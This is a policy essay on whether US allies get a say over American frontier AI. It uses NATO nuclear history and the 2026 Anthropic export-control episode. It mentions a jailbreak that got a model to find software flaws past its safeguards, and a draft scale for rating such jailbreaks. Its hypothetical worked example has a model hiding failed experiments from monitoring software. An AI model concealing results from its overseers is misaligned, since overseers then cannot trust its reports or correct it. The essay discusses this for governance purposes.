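The most common objection to giving allies a say is that AI moves too fast for consultation. American officials made a similar argument at Athens, where they told the allies that nobody would consult during a Soviet nuclear attack. They were right about that case, and a few AI decisions are as urgent. For example, if a model breaks into a foreign network, its owner should switch it off at once and tell the affected governments afterwards.

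Most decisions about deploying AI take far longer than the day or so that NATO's commanders expected their entire nuclear procedure to take. The June order allows the government up to 30 days to review a model before release. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*), and the model launched on 9 July. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June and took about three weeks to lift the controls, the German broadcaster DW reports. If American officials can spend two to four weeks examining a model, allied experts could read the results during that time without adding any delay.

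The reply has limits because the review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, which the Congressional Research Service warns may be too short to find the risks. If American testers need all 30 days, allies would get the findings on the last day. Companies were also reportedly told to submit models as close to launch as possible, by which time they have spent the money and promised the product to customers. NATO's 1956 report defined consultation as discussion in the early stages of policy, and by that standard, consulting allies about a launch-ready model is too late. Allies would do better to ask for a first conversation when training ends.

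Experts also disagree about whether slowing down is wise. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is dangerous because governments may misjudge what their rivals have, and that faster and more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage in effect replies that companies are already cutting corners on safety in their haste. Consulting allies during the existing weeks of review would satisfy both, since it adds no delay and makes development slightly more open. A long allied veto would trouble Kreps much more than it would Brundage.

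The speed objection would become much stronger if AI took over most AI research. A laboratory might then produce a much better model during a 30-day review and replace the one allied ministers were still discussing. Allies would have to agree in advance on which abilities should make a company stop and wait, because there would be no time to negotiate once a model had them.

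## Who decides on allied access to American frontier AI in 2026?

Allied governments faced these problems in practice in 2026, when American companies built models that could break into well-defended computer systems. Most of that year's arguments were about access, meaning permission to use a model, rather than voice, meaning influence over what Americans do with their models. In 1960, for example, West German pilots had access to American bombs, but their government had no say in American war plans.

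### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, became the first AI to beat a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute reports this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Anthropic restricted Mythos to partners in Project Glasswing, who were to use it for defence. In early June it expanded the programme to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

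Stanciuc reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first, and that European Union institutions openly demanded access. American agencies were meanwhile testing the model for both cyber defence and espionage. In one government test, it found flaws in classified American systems within hours.

Anthropic seems to have chosen most of these partners itself, since American officials later objected to some of them. An ally that wanted access in May therefore had to persuade Anthropic, but by mid-June it had to persuade the Commerce Department.

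### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a government order covering both.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had put the models under export controls, so Anthropic would need a licence to supply them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the order blocked foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. Neither that report nor Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions an exception for allies.

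Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates on which access changed:

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | A set of American organisations |
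| 1 July | The public, worldwide | American organisations, with partners abroad still waiting |

The first easing depended on the nationality of the organisation, not of the individual user. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), removed the licence requirement for more than 100 American institutions and "their foreign national employees". French engineers at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but the French government's cyber agency could not.

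On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted all the controls after a national security review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). But Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its international Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos 5. Washington therefore kept a say over foreign access to the stronger model after the formal controls ended.

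Nothing published suggests that Washington consulted an ally before issuing the order or before lifting it. Allies seem to have learned of the cut-off when everyone else did, which puts them below even "informed" on the five-level scale. Talks between Anthropic and the US government ended the cut-off. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had worried officials, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguard.

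American companies had much more influence. Researchers at Amazon found the technique, which got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon then helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence. It is now working with Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging such jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic hopes the scale will help governments decide when to act.

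That amounts to shaping rules in advance, the level West Germany reached in 1969. Amazon probably did more than any European government to determine whether Europeans could use Fable 5 that June. Allies may have complained effectively in private, and any record of it could stay closed for decades, as the NPG's early papers did. But the published reasons for easing the controls were all about safeguards.

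### Washington's reasons

American officials had a serious security argument. One told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems. If a model can find holes in classified networks within hours, it makes sense to fix them before many people have it. The delay also gave allies some protection, since a hacker in St Petersburg could not use Fable 5 against a Dutch hospital while the model was switched off.

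The evidence that prompted the order was weaker than the general argument. According to Anthropic, every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but it named the models, so others could check. If Anthropic is right, cutting off allies did not keep that ability from China.

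Officials also feared leaks. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reports that they worried military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such systems. The concern extended to allied countries. According to Semafor, Washington thought some Mythos partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* goes further, reporting that officials were concerned that a China-linked group had already gained access.

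So an alliance with Washington does not make every company in a country a safe customer. But a Glasswing partner used Mythos on someone else's computers without holding a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could have cut off one suspect company without affecting the others. The United States could not cut off access to a stolen bomb in the same way. Leakage was a good reason to vet foreign partners but a poor reason to exclude the British and French governments along with everyone else.

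Control over access also gives Washington leverage, whether or not officials intended this. Stanciuc, citing Politico, wrote that it would give President Trump unusual leverage at July's NATO summit. A government in a dispute with Washington, as Denmark was over Greenland in January, would have to wonder whether it would lose access, even if no one made an explicit threat.

### The European complaint at Ankara

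NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Anthropic restored Fable 5. In the months before, Washington had widened allied access through Glasswing, blocked it, and then partly restored it. Stanciuc's (2026) *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* called the June order a reversal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation in the use of export controls.

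The Europeans' best argument for access was that they needed it for defence. A Polish power company and an American one may run the same software with the same flaws, and whoever has the stronger model finds those flaws first and can repair or exploit them. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that the allies could have the same abilities as their adversaries if they moved first, which they could hardly do while waiting for permission. The allies also had reason to worry that American agencies were testing Mythos for espionage, since none could be sure that its own networks were off limits.

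According to Semafor, European officials were also frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions. They had no published standard to argue from, because the administration had not explained how it chose the organisations that regained access to Mythos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also complained, writing that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would also help allies, because they could at least see which rule had excluded them.

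Stanciuc reported two days before the summit that the official agenda would barely mention the subject. The allies were being heard, but only in informal conversations and through the press. They were also mostly asking for access. If Washington had agreed to everything, a European cyber agency could have used Mythos to search its own networks, but the Americans would still have decided alone what to train next, when to release it and whom to spy on with it.

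### The British institute

Britain was better placed than the other allies. Its institute was testing Mythos in April, when most European governments could not. In the weeks before Fable 5 came out, the institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. The institute was able to comment before the decision, on safeguards that would protect people in every country where Anthropic sold the model. This is the strongest case in 2026 of an ally being heard on something beyond its own access.

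It is harder to say whether the institute changed anything. Anthropic lists it among the testers but does not separate its findings from the others' or say what the company changed as a result.

The institute's report of 1 December 2026 raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and no one defending the network. The institute concluded that this supported OpenAI's rating of both models' hacking ability as "Critical". But OpenAI had announced that rating for GPT-6 Astra three months earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale. Although OpenAI may have had the British results long before the public did, the published dates show the institute confirming a decision the company had already made.

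Britain's standing with the companies did not carry over to Washington. The June order contained no known exception for Britain, though British officials had helped to test one of the models it covered. The American government acted on Amazon's report, and Anthropic cited the American centre's test to show that its new safeguards worked. Anthropic and OpenAI listened to Britain and gave it access by choice, and either company could stop. That access is still worth having, and it depended on Britain's ability to run tests the companies found useful, much as having its own bomb had helped Britain to win American nuclear cooperation in 1958.

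### The autumn agreements

Governments and companies made three agreements that autumn which might have given allies a formal part.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments between President Trump and American companies ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards will also affect allies, who would need to influence them while Americans are writing them.

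China got a formal arrangement before the allies did. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI with Beijing and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is sensible because an accident with a model could look like an attack, and allies would benefit if the channel prevented a war. But it doesn't include European allies, who also worried about being left out of the US-Soviet agreement of 1973.

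Only the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has allied governments as parties. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

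If the companies keep that promise, France and Canada would be informed of serious incidents, which is the lowest of the five levels but still an improvement on June. The arrangement bypasses Washington, which is an advantage only while the American government tolerates it. A company that had promised to alert Paris would presumably obey an American order to keep quiet.

### OpenAI's models for NATO

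On 17 November OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models through the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs much of the alliance's computing. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) uses "most advanced" where OpenAI uses "advanced". The most advanced model that OpenAI offers to defenders may not be its most advanced model overall.

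The access is substantial. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, counting both input and output. National agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access, as does Ukraine's digital ministry (Zorz, 2026, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*). The EU's cyber agency and its emergency response team used several companies' models to check 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Polish researchers found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment, and the manufacturer fixed them. Europeans had wanted to do this kind of defensive work before Ankara.

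OpenAI granted the access and set its terms. Users get access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, and may do only authorised work such as reviewing code, investigating suspicious activity, and finding and fixing flaws. OpenAI's separate cybersecurity plan lists "preserving visibility and control in deployment" among its five pillars, so the company evidently means to keep some oversight of how customers use these models. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu's *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak*, OpenAI stressed that it follows NATO's principle of responsible and secure use of AI. This principle is the closest thing to an allied rule in the arrangement, but it governs how NATO uses the models and does not cover OpenAI's decisions about them.

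OpenAI could end NATO's access by removing it from the programme, and the Commerce Department could end it by sending OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received on 12 June, which took effect at once. Neither Zorz nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) reports a notice period or any promise that access would continue in a crisis. NATO can therefore use the models but has no positive control over them, and it has no negative control over anything else that OpenAI releases.

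Allies do learn from using the models. At this year's Crossed Swords, an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, participants built and tested AI agents for cyber operations. Officials who have done that will ask better questions about the next model than those who have only read about it. But they learn only about the models OpenAI chooses to give them, and an ally worried about an unreleased model would learn very little about it from Daybreak.

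NATO also has influence as a customer. Dylan Browne, who runs the alliance's communications agency, said that experience with the models would help it to "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". OpenAI may well listen to a large and prestigious customer that could take its business to Anthropic or Google. This would not help NATO against Washington, because the Commerce Department could restrict all three companies. Changing supplier would leave NATO exposed to the same letter unless it switched to a good European model.

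## What an allied planning group for frontier AI would have to contain

When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, allied governments had no committee where they could object. An AI version of the NPG would give them one, but nobody seems to have published a developed plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that borrows from nuclear history, finds that researchers often take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Other researchers use the bodies that handle civil aviation and climate science, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Lawfare offers Europe a different idea from nuclear policy, "AI latency", the capacity to build a good-enough model quickly in a crisis.

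None of these does what the NPG did, which was to let allies advise a government they depended on.

### The nearest proposals

Five days after the June order, G7 leaders had lunch in Evian, France, with the heads of the leading AI companies. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, and that the lunch produced nothing binding. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the head of OpenAI also called for the coalition. It would cover access to advanced models, chip controls that shut out adversaries, and cooperation on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* supports the offer, provided it is made enforceable.

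According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, the summit's narrower compromise rested on "trusted partners", selected countries that Washington would allow to use the strongest models. That would give allies access without any say in what Americans build.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, written after Anthropic's models became available again, contains the proposal closest to a planning group. It calls for a transatlantic working group, "a forum in which AI export-control disputes get resolved" before they cause friction. The group would build on a cybersecurity agreement that the United States and the EU have promised to pursue. The proposal concentrates on disputes over access and has no notice periods or rules for weighing objections.

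Belfield's proposal comes closer on decision-making, since Washington would notify and consult allies before deciding, but only as partners in a joint project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) has the most detailed procedures. It describes a project under direct US government control, in which a board approves each stage. These procedures were not designed for allies, but an allied group could copy the reporting rules and checkpoints.

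### Members and the American counterpart

A group on AI should start small, as the seven-seat NPG did, because detailed work is easier with few members.

NATO is a poor fit for this group. It has secure communications and long experience handling secrets, but many of its 32 members have little to contribute on frontier AI, and it leaves out Japan, South Korea and Australia. The German Marshall Fund argues that no credible system of frontier AI export controls could work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, because of their place in the chip supply chain.

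The international network of government AI safety institutes may be a better base for membership. In 2024 Belfield listed its members as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. These governments either employ people who can test models or have said they will, so they could dispute a test result instead of just hearing about it. The Netherlands would need its own seat because of ASML. Other allies could share two or three rotating seats, as the smaller NPG members once did.

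The EU's seat would be the most contentious, because the EU's rules for American companies give it leverage over them but also give Washington a reason to exclude it.

Choosing the American counterpart is harder than choosing the allies, because Washington does not own the models as it owned the bombs. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes a contest between governments and companies over who controls frontier models. Each would be an incomplete counterpart:

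- The US government can promise to consult before it restricts exports, and can share what its own testers find. But it may not know what a company is doing internally.
- A company can give notice of its own plans, but it cannot protect allies from its government. Even after the June controls ended, the Commerce Department kept the power to pull back access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

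A senior White House official should chair the group, because the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency each control part of the subject and none can commit the others. Companies should attend, but only for discussion of their own models, so that OpenAI does not hear Anthropic's plans. At least one company, OpenAI, has already written that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, and that the US government is well placed to coordinate with international partners.

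### What allies would learn, and when

Small allies could not easily check American briefings to the Nuclear Planning Group, so an AI group should receive test results and the methods used to produce them. It should also receive schedules, descriptions of safeguards and reports of serious incidents. It does not need model weights or companies' training methods, which spies and rival companies would most want.

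Hastings-Woodhouse suggests three occasions for a report: at regular intervals, such as every quarter; whenever computing grows by a set multiple; and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Using all three makes it harder for a dangerous model to go unreported. The second needs a common standard, because in 2025 the companies' own rules differed widely. OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of "effective compute", a measure that also counts more efficient algorithms. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase in effective compute would mean six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

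The Athens Guidelines covered a single act, but an AI group would need a list of them, each of which would oblige Washington or a company to consult:

1. A company plans a training run above an agreed size. The trigger has to be size because, as Belfield notes, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.
2. A company plans to let a new model do AI research internally, or to give it important new permissions.
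3. A company plans to release a model or publish its weights.
4. Washington plans to restrict allied access to a model already in use.
5. Washington plans to change its general rules for the military use of frontier models.

The fourth trigger would have mattered in June. According to the German Marshall Fund, the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, and the American order overrode the arrangement within days.

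The list of reportable abilities should start well below the point at which anyone would want to stop a project, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. If the first report arrives only when a model is dangerous, the allies' first discussion will be about an emergency.

### Time limits, extra weight and overrides

NATO promised consultation "time and circumstances permitting" and left the US president to judge whether they did. Canada's arrangement with the United States was more precise. A 1963 agreement required both governments to authorise the use of nuclear warheads stored in Canada, and *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) describes a 1965 exchange of notes that listed the emergencies in which the joint air defence commander could act without Canadian approval. An AI agreement could likewise set a normal period for consultation and a short list of exceptions, such as a model that is breaking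 into a foreign network. A rival's progress should not be on the list, because a company could cite it every time to avoid consultation.

Messages can travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to an American system for urgent intelligence, created in 1959, which cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Deliberation takes longer, so the rules should also let the company proceed if allies do not answer before the deadline. Otherwise one slow government would have an unintended veto.

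NATO never defined how much "special weight" the countries most directly affected should get. For AI, the countries with the strongest claims would be those that host the computers and those whose power grids or hospitals run software the model can break into. The simplest definition of special weight would be a right to a written American answer before the decision, while other members would get one afterwards.

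The last choice is what happens if Washington goes ahead regardless. NATO's rules set no penalty for a president who ignored the Council, though allies could still have withheld help. Majnemer notes that several countries without American bombs, including Poland and the Czech Republic, support NATO's nuclear mission with refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. They might refuse to support a strike outside NATO's procedures, but the United States could use its own forces instead.

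An AI group could attach similar consequences to an override by Washington, which would discourage one without preventing it. Washington would give its reasons in writing. Any member could publish its dissent, as Denmark and Greece did in NPG communiqués, and could withdraw its testers or stop hosting the system.

### Going beyond being heard

A group with all these features would put its members at the second of the five levels of voice, where Washington informs them and hears their views before it decides. Three additions could give them more say.

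An allied planning group would need evaluators inside the American AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release. Grimm thinks that Germany's institute and others could build lasting relationships with American companies if they hired people as capable as Britain's. Testers on site would learn about problems before ministers did and could check American claims. But presence alone does not give allies influence. Posting allied officers to the American bomber command in the 1960s did not lead to meaningful consultation. Evaluators would start to shape the rules only if a company agreed to respond to their findings before going ahead.

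The group would need guidelines agreed in advance, which is how West Germany reached the third level in 1969. The AI guidelines should state which abilities require a company to wait, what evidence it must produce, and which safeguards it needs. They should be published so that employees, journalists and parliaments can notice a breach, which they could not do with NATO's secret guidelines. Washington could still abandon them, much as the second Trump administration set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's principles for military AI. Companies are more likely to keep to guidelines that are written into their contracts or law.

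**Consent for systems in allied data centres.** Italy's 1962 agreement is a good model because its wording is plain. It allowed the use of American weapons stored in Italy "only in agreement with the Governments of Italy and the United States". An ally with the same clause for AI would have a veto, the fourth level, over which systems ran on its soil.

The value of that veto would depend on who operates the data centre. Majnemer points out that Italian crews would deliver the bombs stored at Ghedi air base, while American crews would deliver those at Aviano. Italy could ground its own pilots, but stopping the Americans would mean obstructing an ally's aircraft. Similarly, a government could easily halt a system in a data centre run by a domestic company, but if an American company ran the site remotely, the government might have to cut off the site's electricity.

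Host governments may be able to refuse more in future. According to a 2026 commentary from Uppsala University, newer techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so an ally could host part of a frontier model's training. But nobody has shown that these techniques work at the scale of the largest models, Europe has only about a tenth of America's operational AI computing capacity, and most companies could move the work home if a host refused it.

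### A worked example

In this hypothetical case, an American company has trained a model much stronger than anything it sells. Starting in 21 days, it plans to let thousands of copies run its AI research, designing experiments and rewriting the code that trains later models. An eighth of the computing would take place in Canada. The allied group includes Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

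Under Athens-style wording, Washington promises to consult allies before any major new use of a frontier model, "time and circumstances permitting". Under the stronger rules, the company must notify American officials and the group on the same day, and allied evaluators already work on site. Washington must answer objections in writing by day 14. Anything run in Canada requires Canada's consent. Published guidelines also forbid a company to let a model rewrite training code until testers have shown that its monitoring works.

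| Day | Athens-style wording | Stronger rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company tells American officials, who begin testing. Allies hear nothing. | The company notifies everyone. American, British and Japanese testers begin work. |
| 8 | American testers find that the model sometimes hides failed experiments from the monitoring software. | The testers find the same flaw and report it to all members. |
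| 10 | Officials in Washington discuss the flaw with the company. | The group meets. Most members want a limited start and a review after 60 days. Japan, worried about China, would accept the original plan. |
| 14 | The company promises better monitoring. | Washington replies in writing. The company will not let the model rewrite training code yet, but it rejects the review. |
| 17 | Washington briefs allies for an hour without showing them the test results. | Canada refuses consent for its data centre unless the review takes place. |
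| 19 | Britain asks for a delay, Japan for access and Germany for the test results. | The company moves the Canadian share of the work to Texas. |
| 21 | Washington says that circumstances do not permit more discussion. The company starts as planned. | The company starts, with the model barred from rewriting training code. Canada and Germany publish their objections. |

The company starts on day 21 in both versions, so the stronger rules add no delay beyond the move from Canada. The allies learn of the plan on day 1 instead of day 17, and they have their own evidence of the flaw. Because they meet before replying, most of them make the same request, which is harder to dismiss than three unrelated ones.

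The only effective restriction on the model comes from guidelines that the allies helped write before the case arose. Canada's veto keeps the model out of Canada but does not restrict it in Texas, where it runs. The group's request for a review fails because the company had no obligation to accept one.

The company could also ignore the guidelines. Washington might have no clear legal power to stop it, since export controls are designed to keep a model from foreigners and the June order created no licensing power. The guidelines would still matter, because the company would have to break a published promise in front of its own staff and foreign testers.

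A 60-day review might also come too late, since a model that speeds up research could help produce its successor within that time. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes approving internal use for particular purposes, with a new decision whenever the model gets more permissions. In the example, the company would have to return to the group before letting the model rewrite training code.

### American objections

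American officials would probably object first to delay. If a company led its nearest Chinese rival by three months, a three-week wait would use up nearly a quarter of that lead, and several waits a year could use up all of it. The best reply is that consultation can run alongside testing, as in the example, if the company gives notice when testing starts.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way for the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries' military AI. They call multilateral frameworks for AI "a diversion at best", mainly because they expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while democracies obey it.

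That reasoning is much weaker against a group of allies, whose courts and parliaments make secret cheating harder. Dodge and Hochberg also need those allies, because they want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and trained people, which they note are "concentrated in Western and allied hands". They would get allied cooperation partly through American pressure. Consultation might get it with less harm to relations with allies, and the June order shows the harm pressure can do. According to the German Marshall Fund, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, and leading voices said the order had pushed allies away and weakened collective defence.

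The risk of leaks is the hardest objection to answer fully. Dodge and Hochberg recall Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. Belfield replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive military intelligence with NATO allies, and even more with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A group that received test results but no weights would have much less to leak than Atoms for Peace did. Still, a report that a model can break into a certain kind of network would help an attacker, and news of a release date would help a competitor. The group would need few members, security clearances, and criminal penalties for officials who passed information to companies at home, and any member that leaked should lose its seat.

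### The allied objection

Allied governments might object that the group would give them responsibility without power. If the company's model in the example caused an accident, German voters could ask why their government had known for three weeks and not stopped it. In the 1950s, some Danish officials feared similar pressure from voters.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that evidence of American volatility keeps growing, and that a country that wants a sovereign strategy has to compete at the frontier itself. He calls anything else "sovereignty theatre". A planning group would not meet that standard, because it would last only as long as Washington wanted it to.

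The best reply is that allies would need years to build a frontier model of their own, and American models will affect them in the meantime whether or not anyone consults them. A seat would require little of them and would not stop them from building one. It would also help them judge how far behind they were.

This reply holds only if a member is free to say publicly that it objected. Otherwise, a government would share the blame for decisions it had opposed and would do better to stay out.
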